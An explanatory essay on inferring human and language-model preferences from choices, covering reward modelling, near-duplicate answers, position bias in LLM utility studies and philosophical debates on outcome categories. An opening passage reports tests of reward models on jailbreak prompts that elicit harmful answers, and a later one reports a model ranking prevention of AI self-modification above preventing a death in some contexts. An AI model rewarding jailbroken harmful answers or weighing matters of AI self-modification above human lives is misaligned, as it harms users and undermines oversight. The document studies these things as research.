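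The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model fitted to the combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13.4 percent in one version of the method and 20.3 percent in another. It also lowered accuracy at identifying the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts by about two percentage points. A model fitted only to the harmlessness comparisons gave the harmful answer a higher reward 3.7 percent of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

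A low r² doesn't show what is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational judgments as hidden context too, so an answer may have a high variance because two groups want different things or because it is hard to judge. They recommend reading the answers with the highest variance to find out which. The variances can also be hard to estimate from comparisons alone, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding two coarse labels to determine them.

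### Near-copies of an answer

A list of answers can also be too fine. The Borda count depends on which other answers are on the list, so adding a near-copy of one answer can change how the others rank. For example, suppose 70 percent of raters rank three descriptions of Paris in the order romance, art, food, and the other 30 percent rank them art, food, romance. Romance has the highest Borda count, but if a second food description is added and every rater ranks it just below the first, art overtakes romance.

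| Share of comparisons won | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food description | 70% | 65% | 15% |
| Two near-identical food descriptions | 70% | 77% | 27% each |

Every rater prefers art to food, so a second food description adds another comparison that art always wins. Art now has the highest reward, although no rater's preferences have changed and 70 percent still prefer romance to art.

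In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard fit has this weakness even when the copies are nearly identical to the original. They correct it by weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer on the list. Exact copies split one weight between them, much as similar paths did in the robot example. In the Paris example, the two food descriptions would together count as one, and romance would rank first again. They also prove that the effect of adding a near-copy shrinks to zero as the copy approaches the original, as long as small differences between answers make only small differences to the raters.

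They also tried the correction on descriptions of Paris written by the language model GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated the raters. Under the standard fit, adding near-copies changed the top topic from romance to art. Under the weighted fit, each topic's average reward stayed about the same. They built this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common near-copies are in real data.

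As with the robot's paths, the correction depends on how the developer measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point may have similar embeddings, even if one recommends ten times the dose of the other.

The weighted fit still ranks answers by a weighted Borda count, so it wouldn't have helped the Pell Grant answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a different weighting, by Hollender and Kraiczy, that can make the ranking follow majority preferences. Such a ranking would keep romance above art however many food descriptions there were, but it would also leave the Pell Grant last, because 80 percent of raters prefer each of the other answers to it.

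### When a language model always answers "A"

Researchers use similar methods to infer values from language models' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer "A" or "B". Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better, and for the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes showed cyclic preferences.

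The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever was option A. Pooling turns this into a 50–50 split, so the car and the money get the same utility. If the researchers had instead counted the same outcome in different positions as separate outcomes, as with the diner who always took the first dish on the menu, they would have inferred a strong preference for the car when it was option A and a strong preference for the money when the money was option A.

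Mazeika and colleagues argue that picking "A" in both orders is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000 in both orders, so it wasn't ignoring the options. This is a good argument for pooling the two orders, although it shows only that the point of indifference lies between $1,000 and $10,000. They also found that pooling made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. This is weaker evidence, since pooling also removes variation that no utility function over the outcomes could have predicted.

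*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports their interpretation. The order of the options decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one option had both a better return and a lower risk. It decided 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of choices between options with equal estimated utility. But order effects can be widespread when models find a choice difficult. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices involving different time horizons, and several model families changed their answer in more than half of pairs when the options swapped places.

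Even if position matters only when a model is nearly indifferent, averaging over both orders can distort the size of its preferences. The table assumes that the model follows the logit rule and that being listed first adds 3 to an option's utility.

| True utility gap | Picks the better option when it is first | Picks it when it is second | Average | Gap inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
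| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 99.99% | 95% | 98% | 3.7 |

The larger gap is 6 times the smaller one but appears about 18 times as large. Researchers can avoid this distortion by estimating the effect of position separately, so that order affects the predicted choices but not the utilities. The distortion matters most for claims about how much of one outcome a model would trade for another.

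### Indifferent or not reading?

A model could also pick the same letter every time because it isn't responding to the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare this to a student who marks the first answer to every question without reading the question. If the examiner swaps the order of the answers on half the papers, the student appears perfectly balanced.

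One study gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with its options in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8, used through a subscription command-line tool, favored the same letter in both orders on 11 dilemmas. This fell to seven through the developer interface, and to four when reasoning mode was also turned on. A measure of how one-sided the model's choices were, from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 with the command-line tool to 0.66 with the developer interface, and stayed about the same, at 0.64, with reasoning on. A researcher who had used only the command-line tool would have thought the model much closer to neutral than one who had used the developer interface.

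Won and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning mode reveals the model's true values. They recommend reporting how often a model sticks to one letter alongside any measure of its preferences. They calculate that an indifferent model would stick to one letter on about a third of the dilemmas by chance, so 11 out of 18 is unusual but seven is not. Changing the stakes, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the car, would also help distinguish a nearly indifferent model from one that ignores the options, because only the first should switch when one option gets much better.

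### Wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues found that rewording the question, changing the option labels and translating the prompts had little effect on the rankings they inferred for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But changing which answers a model can give may have a large effect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time when the scale included it, but favored some countries over others when they removed that option.

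The two results are compatible. GPT-4o may have slight preferences that show up only when it has to choose, or it may have been trained to call all lives equal whenever it can. Researchers who offer only the forced choice can't tell whether the ranking reflects preferences strong enough to matter.

The task in which a question is asked can also change a model's choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 61 percent of outcomes changed rank reliably between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was typically about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another.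 In a related experiment on how one model ranked countries, context had a reliable effect in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing.

For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

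The value of preventing a death probably shouldn't depend on whether the model is writing an essay or a script. If its judgments differ between the two, the model may be predicting what a student or a video presenter would say, which Trhlik and colleagues can't distinguish from a change in its own preferences. Splitting outcomes by task helps predict what the model will write, but the resulting utilities may not be the model's own values.

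Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the values models assign to outcomes in A-or-B questions carry over to other tasks. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When they simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 percent of the time. A ranking that predicts a model's answers to A-or-B questions may therefore reveal little about what affects its other behavior.

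### Several rankings in one model

Even when the wording and order are fixed, a single ranking may not fit a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to make the same comparisons. In one task, the models chose whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

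Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, and that pooling its answers then produces cycles, as pooling votes can. In that case, the hidden context would lie within a single model. Their test rules out a single ranking with equal noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. This could explain some of the irregularities, but not a lasting cycle like the one above.

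In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. But Chawla and colleagues also found several rankings when they asked which of two US cities had more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The question has a correct answer, so this difference presumably came from confusion about Denver. The several rankings in the runaway car task could also come from confusion rather than from several sets of values.

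## Can simplicity or predictive accuracy pick the right level of detail?

Chawla and colleagues judged their mixtures of rankings by how well the mixtures predicted choices not used to fit them. Many modelers would like to choose outcome categories the same way, splitting an outcome only when better predictions justify the extra complexity.

This rule is good at avoiding needless splits. Suppose the canteen customer eats there for 200 days, and the menu lists soup first on 100 days and second on the other 100. She takes soup on 90 of the days when it is listed first and on 20 of the days when it is listed second.

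| Outcome categories | Utility differences to estimate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Soup and salad | 1 | −137.6 |
| Each dish split by position on the menu | 2 | −82.5 |
| Each dish split by date | 200 | 0 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the whole record, so 0 is a perfect fit. Under a common rule, the Akaike information criterion, an extra parameter is justified only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Splitting by position meets this test because it raises the log-likelihood by 55 with one parameter. Also splitting by date does not, because it adds 198 more parameters and raises the log-likelihood by only another 82.5.

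Held-out prediction leads to the same choice without an explicit penalty. The modeler fits each model to some days and uses it to predict others. The date model has no information about a new day, so its prediction is 50–50. If her habits don't change, the position model gives her actual picks a typical probability of 66 percent, while the model with two dishes does barely better than guessing. A Bayesian comparison also penalizes flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) explains that it averages a model's fit over all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. In a very flexible model, many of those values fit badly, which lowers the average.

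### A bias that predicts the same picks

These tests show that position affects her choices, but a modeler can explain the effect by keeping one utility for each dish, whatever its position, and adding a bias b towards the dish that comes first. If u is the utility of soup minus that of salad, the log odds that she takes soup are u + b when soup comes first and u − b when it comes second. Her choices give log odds of ln(90/10) = 2.20 and ln(20/80) = −1.39, so u is 0.41 and b is 1.79. On this model, she mildly prefers soup and has a strong habit of taking the first dish.

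Under the split model, she instead prefers first-listed soup to second-listed salad by 2.20, and first-listed salad to second-listed soup by 1.39. Both models have two parameters, and each pick has the same probability under one as under the other, so neither a complexity penalty nor another year of lunch data can distinguish them.

On a longer menu of ten dishes, splitting each dish by position leaves 19 utility differences to estimate, whereas the bias model needs nine for the dishes and one number for the bias. If position has the same effect on every dish, a penalty on extra parameters will favor the bias model. But a modeler who attributes the effect to taste can also use just ten numbers, by assuming that the diner values coming first equally for every dish. We can use the penalty to justify describing the effect of position with one number, but not to determine whether that number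 measures a taste or a bias.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. Her policy is p(R). They ask whether an observer who knows her whole policy and how the world responds to every action can work out R.

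He can't, because many pairs produce the same policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Her true planner, applied to the negative of any reward it receives | The negative of her true reward |

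The planner in the first row ignores the reward, so it fits any reward function. The second row describes a fully rational person with the kind of reward that Shah gave his twitching robot. The last row works because the two minus signs cancel.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, can favor the true pair over such contrived pairs only slightly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. In the simplest pair that fits her policy, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and a short extra instruction turns the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table. For the second row, the instruction is to give 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to the rest. If such instructions add at most c bits, each of these three pairs is within c bits of the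 simplest, so the true pair can't be more than c bits simpler than any of them. The reversed pair in the last row also takes only a few bits more to specify than the true one.

A penalty on the number of parameters would have counted the second pair's reward for each situation separately. A penalty on program length doesn't, because the program can look up what she does instead of listing the rewards.

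More observation doesn't help, since every pair in the table predicts everything the customer will ever do, including what she says. If we ask her why she took the soup and she says she just picks the first thing she reads, each planner would have produced that answer too. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, and engineers could build the same satellite with either one. With preferences, it matters which pair we choose, because canteen staff who believed the last row of the table would bring the customer whatever she liked least.

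### Would fixing the categories help?

If the modeler allows only one utility for soup and one for salad, the reward can't depend on position, so he can no longer explain her choices as a taste for whatever she does. But the reversed pair still fits her choices. Suppose she prefers salad by 0.41, tends to pick the dish she likes less, and has the same pull of 1.79 towards the first dish. She would then take soup exactly as often as before. Hardly anyone would believe this account, because people usually choose what they like, but that is an assumption about the planner, not something the modeler can learn from her lunches.

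Categories may add another unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner and the reward vary but take the list of situations as given. The philosopher Aronowitz argues that an agent's values can also lie in how it divides the space of possibilities. If so, an observer would have to infer the agent's planner, reward and division of outcomes from the same policy.

### Objections to the theorem

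Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair needs an extremely long program. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take short programs, though nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

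Simplicity is an awkward guide to categories because a modeler who looks for the simplest ones has already favored some of them by choosing a vocabulary. A language with basic words for "soup" and "salad" needs extra symbols to mention position, while one with basic words for "top dish" and "bottom dish" can describe the customer's habit very briefly but needs extra symbols to mention soup.

Critics have also questioned the claim that the true pair is more complex than the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state it only as a conjecture, but they support it by pointing out that human biases are irregular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and thousands of years of work on human rationality haven't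 produced a simple rule for separating values from mistakes.

One critic replied that this shows only that the true pair is complex, not that it is more complex than other ways of generating the same behavior. If values and biases actually produce a person's behavior, the shortest program for her policy may well contain them, and the contrived pairs would then be slightly longer. The critic added that similar reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. Defenders answered that the true pair also specifies how far each action falls short of her best option, and that this information takes extra bits unless some simple rule can extract it from the policy.

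The critic seems right that the conjecture is unproved, and a small difference in length could matter a lot. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a true pair 10 bits shorter than its reverse would be about 1,000 times as likely. But switching to another reasonable language could easily remove a 10-bit advantage, so the argument from simplicity would still depend on the choice of language.

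In reports published by NeurIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, referees raised related doubts about an earlier version. One referee thought the assumption about the true pair's complexity was strong, and wanted an upper limit on the constant that defines "comparable" simplicity, since a large constant would allow a vast number of pairs. After the authors replied, the referee found the assumption convincing, but still thought that the part of the theorem that doesn't involve simplicity closely followed a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues. Another referee objected that standard methods perform well even if they don't recover the true reward. That is a fair defense of those methods when a robot is copying a skilled driver, but not when it is supposed to avoid the driver's mistakes.

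### A taste for winning

Psychologists face the same choice between a bias and a preference when they explain why people's valuations depend on context. In one experiment, 800 people learned about pairs of symbols by trial and error. In some pairs, each symbol paid either 10 points or nothing, and in others, either 1 point or nothing. The better symbol in each pair paid out 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent. The experimenters then paired the symbols differently. When people chose between a symbol that paid 10 points 25 percent of the time (2.5 on average) and one that paid 1 point 75 percent of the time (0.75 on average), they picked the more valuable symbol only 42 percent of the time.

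The usual explanation is range adaptation, in which the brain rescales each result by the best and worst results available in its context:

rescaled reward = (reward − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Winning 1 point in a pair that pays 1 or 0 then feels as good as winning 10 in a pair that pays 10 or 0. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people instead value reaching a goal, here choosing the best option available. Their model learns from

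ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × points,

where the goal reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In effect, they split "1 point" into two outcomes, depending on whether the person could have done better.

Suppose that 10 points count as 1 and that a symbol reaches the goal whenever it gives its pair's top reward. At this experiment's average ω of 0.56, the symbol that gives 10 points a quarter of the time is worth 0.25, while the other is worth 0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.075, or about 0.45, so the ranking reverses.

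Molinaro and Collins fitted both models and some others to three earlier data sets and a new experiment. The table shows the share of participants whose behavior the comparison attributed to each of the two main models.

| Data | Participants | Goal reward | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small prizes | 800 | 34% | 19% |
| Gains and losses of different sizes | 60 | 45% | 52% |
| Gains and losses with different odds | 75 | 50% | 39% |
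| New experiment | 50 | 83% | 9% |

Molinaro and Collins designed the new experiment so that the models would make different predictions. People learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Besides seeing all three symbols together, they often saw the middle symbol of one set against the 14-point symbol, and the middle symbol of the other set against the 86-point symbol. Both middle symbols had the same value and belonged to sets with the same range, so range adaptation predicted no real preference between them. But one was usually the winner and the other usually the loser. When people later chose between them, they took the usual winner 76 percent of the time. Molinaro and Collins had registered their prediction of this preference in advance, and it held up in a replication with 55 people.

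This is much stronger evidence than a better fit to old data, but it depends on what counts as a context. If people treated each pair as its own context, the usual winner would have been at the top of its range and the usual loser at the bottom, and range adaptation would have made the same prediction. To discourage people from treating the pairs separately, Molinaro and Collins ran another version in which the unavailable third symbol stayed on the screen, and got the same result.

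Even a clear win for the goal model wouldn't show that the choices serve people's values. In the study with 75 participants, "gain" symbols could win 1 point or nothing, and "loss" symbols could lose 1 point or nothing. When a gain symbol that had been the worse one in its old pair was matched with a loss symbol that had been the better one in its old pair, people chose the gain symbol only 40 percent of the time. Choosing the loss symbol brings fewer points and never does better than choosing the gain symbol, so it fails by the goal model's own standard too. The model explains how people came to like the loss symbol, but they still seem to be making a mistake by relying on an old comparison.

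A 2018 study combined points with rescaled rewards in a formula that, for its task, was mathematically equivalent to the goal model. The study describes this formula as a form of rescaling, while Molinaro and Collins see it as the pursuit of a goal.

### Preferences that save effort

In *Planning and preferences*, a draft from May 2026, Lepauvre and Kiebel apply a similar idea to planning errors. They reanalyzed a game in which 40 people received offers of 1 to 4 points. Accepting an offer used 1 or 2 units of energy, and rejecting it added 1 unit, up to a maximum of 6. Players knew how much energy accepting would use in the current block of four offers and in the next one. A good player had to think ahead, since accepting a small offer could mean missing a large one later.

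The researchers calculated the best strategy and found that people departed from it in regular ways, such as taking too many large offers and too few small ones. They added a "preference" for each offer size, energy level and energy cost to the logit rule. The resulting model predicted choices better than planning alone, and better than an earlier model with its own bias terms. The draft's supplement, *Supplementary 1 Choice model comparison*, reports how much worse the predictions became without each part of the model. The measure is the log probability of each choice, predicted from all the others and summed over choices.

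| Part removed | Loss of predictive fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Link between planning and strength of preference | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Preferences about future cost | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Preferences about current cost | 46.0 | 9.8 |
| Planning | 87.7 | 17.3 |
| Preferences about offers | 136.3 | 19.3 |
| Preferences about energy | 142.6 | 18.0 |

The software flagged all of these estimates as possibly unreliable, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. The larger losses still suggest that people both planned ahead and responded directly to the offer and their energy.

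These responses are probably not preferences in the sense that matters for someone's welfare. The experimenters had told people to collect as many points as possible, and a player who takes too many 4-point offers ends up with fewer. Lepauvre and Kiebel suggest that people use simple rules, such as accepting high offers, to avoid the effort of planning. Consistent with this, people answered faster when their preferences were strong, and planning influenced their choices more when their preferences were weak, although the table shows that including this last effect improved prediction only slightly. The fitted model is the same whether people use these rules to save effort or really enjoy large offers more than the points justify. An assistant playing on someone's behalf should ignore the rules and maximize points in the first case, but accept more large offers in the second.

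### Measuring what a theory rules out

Predictive accuracy can also flatter a theory that would have fitted almost anything. In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by its hit rate, the share of observations it fits, minus its area, the share of possible observations it allows. (For a consumption test, the area is one minus Bronars's power.)

Maurice's holidays show how the score works for outcome categories. Suppose travelers choose between home, Rome and mountaineering, first in each possible pair and then from all three, which allows 24 patterns of choice. The hit rates in the table are made up.

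| Outcome categories | Patterns allowed | Travelers who fit | Selten's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three holidays | 6 (25%) | 60% | 0.35 |
| Home split by whether mountaineering is available | 10 (42%) | 85% | 0.43 |
| Every holiday split by menu | 24 (100%) | 100% | 0 |

Selten's score favors Maurice's own split, at 0.43, and gives no credit for labeling everything by its menu. But a theory with three holidays and a bias for or against home whenever mountaineering is available would also score 0.43, because it allows the same ten patterns.

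Einsiedler points out that the score is less useful for theories that predict exact numbers. A straight line and a very wavy curve both cover zero area on a page, though the curve can pass close to many more sets of points. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) therefore measures restrictiveness by fitting a theory to random, hypothetical data sets that satisfy only basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less. A theory that fits nearly all of them isn't restrictive.

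Restrictiveness complements a measure of accuracy called completeness, which Fudenberg developed with other coauthors:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

If a simple baseline has an error of 10 on new data, the best possible predictor an error of 4, and the theory an error of 5, then the theory's completeness is 5/6, or 83 percent. A useful split should raise completeness a lot while lowering restrictiveness only a little.

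Einsiedler argues that researchers should also choose plausible values for a theory's parameters before seeing the data. She tested three theories on experiments in which people stated the sure amount they valued as much as a lottery. With parameters taken from earlier research instead of fitted to the new data, expected utility kept 85 percent of its fitted completeness, and prospect theory, which lets people distort probabilities, kept 66 percent. Disappointment aversion kept only 3 percent. That theory gives extra weight to results that fall short of what the gamble was worth, which in effect splits each prize by whether it disappoints. The split could fit these people's answers after the fact, but estimates of how strongly earlier subjects minded disappointment barely helped predict them.

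## Which differences between outcomes may count as preferences?

The canteen records fit two explanations equally well: people like whatever comes first on the menu, or they take it out of habit. We can't tell which explanation is right from behavior alone. Philosophers have proposed rules about what a person can rationally care about, AI researchers have considered how a mind reaches its decisions, and economists have tried to separate what people choose from the circumstances in which they choose it.

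Three cases help compare these proposals. A shopper offers more for a bar of chocolate after seeing a high random number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A gambler takes a guaranteed million because she would regret losing it. A guest takes the smaller apple out of politeness. Splitting outcomes can make all three choices count as expressing preferences. Most people would accept that for politeness and reject it for anchoring, while opinions about regret differ.

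### Broome's two remedies

John Broome used Maurice's holidays to show where unlimited splitting leads, and he proposed two ways to limit it. Under his principle of individuation, two results are different outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his requirement of indifference, the modeler can split outcomes freely, but a rational person must be indifferent between two of them unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference. Under either rule, both versions of staying home have the same value unless Maurice has a good reason to prefer one to the other. Without such a reason, his cyclic preferences are irrational.

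Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains that Broome regards the two rules as essentially the same condition because both depend on what he calls a justifier, a fact that makes one outcome better or worse than another. If turning down the mountains to stay home is cowardly, that makes staying home worse, so Maurice is entitled to his split. Rudeness makes taking the big apple worse in the same way. A random number isn't a justifier, because it doesn't change the chocolate. The shopper couldn't justify her choice by saying the high number made her think of luxury brands, since Broome holds that bringing different considerations to mind doesn't make an outcome better.

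Feelings are harder to classify. In Filipović's variation on the story, Maurice would stay home and watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so if he had just turned down a trip to see some. To decide whether this feeling is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying home worse. But Filipović argues that we can't know this without first deciding whether it is rational for Maurice to distinguish the outcomes because of how he feels.

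Filipović also describes Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Filipović asks why Herb's hatred isn't a justifier if Maurice's silliness is. Broome seems to need a list of feelings that people may rationally act on.

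Herb's case seems easier than this suggests, because his own aim provides a test of which differences matter. The alternatives on offer don't change what a Fiat share will earn, so his feelings give him no reason to count it as a different outcome when the alternatives change. The difficulty returns if Herb says he also wants to avoid unpleasant feelings. A modeler who follows Broome then has to decide how much such feelings matter, so she needs a theory of what is good for Herb before she can infer what he values.

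### Asking about impossible choices

The philosopher James Dreier thought Maurice's preferences could be rational as long as he really cared about the difference between the two versions of staying home. To test this, Dreier asks Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying home without looking like a coward, a choice he can never face. Transitivity requires him to prefer staying home. If he would still rather climb, or if he had never noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational.

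Mamou offers two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She has no reason to prefer any version of staying home to skiing, so she would fail the test, yet she seems as reasonable as Maurice. Alanis has the same reasons as Mauricette, but the relief of avoiding homesickness matters more to her than skiing. She would therefore rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go skiing, so she passes the test. Mamou doesn't think this preference justifies her cycle, which depends on how she feels about Rome.

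Dreier could reply that the questions should fit the person's reasons. For Mauricette, the outcome that changes is Rome, so we should ask whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to home, and skiing to Rome with homesickness. She probably does. Mamou expects such a reply and objects that people might have to check a huge number of imaginary comparisons. If each of ten options is labeled by the alternative it was chosen over, there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs of them, but a person can face only 45 of those pairs. In practice, though, a questioner could ask Maurice for his reasons and test only the distinction between outcomes that those reasons support.

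Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb could have every imaginary preference that the test requires, including a preference for "a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault" over "a Volkswagen". He would then pass the test, even though his choices still look irrational. Dreier's questions can expose an excuse that someone made up afterwards, but they can't show that a sincere concern is sensible. They do give a clear answer about the anchored shopper, because if she doesn't know that the number affected her, she can't have been acting on a concern about it.

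### What people notice and what they want

Philip Pettit thought that people desire properties of outcomes, and that decision theorists therefore need everyday psychology to determine which outcomes are the same. Mamou illustrates the idea with John, who wants to go to the movies but knows this will disappoint his mother. Going to the movies has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. On this view, a modeler should split outcomes by the properties that motivate the person. Mamou finds the appeal to everyday psychology unconvincing, because Pettit doesn't explicitly defend it.

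Dietrich and List (2016) formalize the idea in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. In each context, certain properties of the options motivate the person and she ignores the rest. A shopper might care whether a yoghurt is low-fat, but not whether its label has an odd number of letters. She chooses the option whose bundle of motivating properties ranks highest, and the ranking of bundles is the same in every context.

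Context can affect a person's choice in two ways. It can change which properties motivate her. Dietrich and List call this context-variance and suspect that it causes many framing effects. Or she can care about a property that depends on the context, such as politeness, which they call context-relatedness.

This comes close to separating anchoring from politeness, but the canteen records fit both descriptions. The customer may always want the dish that comes first, which would be context-relatedness. Or seeing soup first may make her think about warmth, while seeing salad first makes her think about freshness, which would be context-variance. If she likes both properties, she will take soup in one case and salad in the other, although her ranking of properties never changes. Dietrich and List acknowledge that context-variance is not always a fault. A diner who thinks about salt only when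 the menu lists it may choose better as a result.

Describing options by their properties still requires choosing categories. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of a biscuit, so a realistic model must describe the alternatives in enough detail to include everything that matters to the person.

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) doubts that people usually have such fine-grained preferences in their heads. We normally explain why someone drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee, without adding that she preferred coffee in the morning, on a day when she wasn't late and had left enough for her flatmate. Thoma recommends treating fine-grained preferences as descriptions of choices, from which we can infer the coarser attitudes behind those choices. If she is right, Maurice may simply dislike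 danger and looking cowardly, and work out his answers to Dreier's questions only when asked. An assistant would then do better to learn those two dislikes than his rankings of hypothetical holidays.

### Keeping the outcomes coarse

Mamou himself proposes separating the choice of categories from the test of consistency. He argues that anyone who describes a decision assumes the description includes everything the person deciding cares about. Maurice can't make that assumption about both a description with three outcomes and one with four. He can use decision theory to test whether his preferences are consistent under either description, but he needs a separate "theory of representation" to choose between them.

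One of Mamou's examples is a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. People usually prefer a program that saves 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But they also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to a program under which 400 people die. The two choices are identical in terms of lives. We can call the answers inconsistent only if we assume that "saved" and "doesn't die" are the same outcome to the people answering.

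Mamou leaves the theory of representation for later work, and Filipović thinks such a theory would face a dilemma. If it allowed any distinction that a person finds relevant, Herb could keep his distinction, and hardly any choices would be irrational. If it excluded some distinctions that people care about, it would need a reason other than consistency.

Checking which inconsistencies cost people money may not identify the right categories, because Maurice could lose money even with his four outcomes. He pays to exchange mountaineering for Rome, and then Rome for staying home. When a trader offers him the mountains again, staying home starts to look cowardly, so he pays to go. Broome thinks this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the new offer spoils what he already had. Filipović replies that the trader has used no information that Maurice lacks, and concludes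 that protection from such trades requires consistency over things people can actually exchange. The danger may be mostly theoretical, since a 2016 review of over 100 studies, cited by Filipović, found no evidence that people with inconsistent preferences get exploited like this.

Filipović would rather keep outcomes coarse and accept that rational people can have cyclic preferences. Not wanting to look like a coward would then be one of Maurice's reasons for choosing, and staying home would remain a single outcome. This removes the need for rules about when to split outcomes, but no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. An assistant booking Maurice's holiday would still have to find out whether he minds looking like a coward.

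### A wheel and a bar of chocolate

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior and simplicity aren't enough to separate biases from values. Armstrong suggests looking inside the decision-maker. His example is a simplified human who watches a film and then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one film, a character wondering what to pay for the bar spins a wheel, which lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts.

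The viewer offers £1 after a film shows the low number on the wheel or a bar without nuts, and £3 after a film shows the high number or a bar with nuts. An observer who sees only the prices could split "the bar" into two outcomes by the number as easily as by the nuts.

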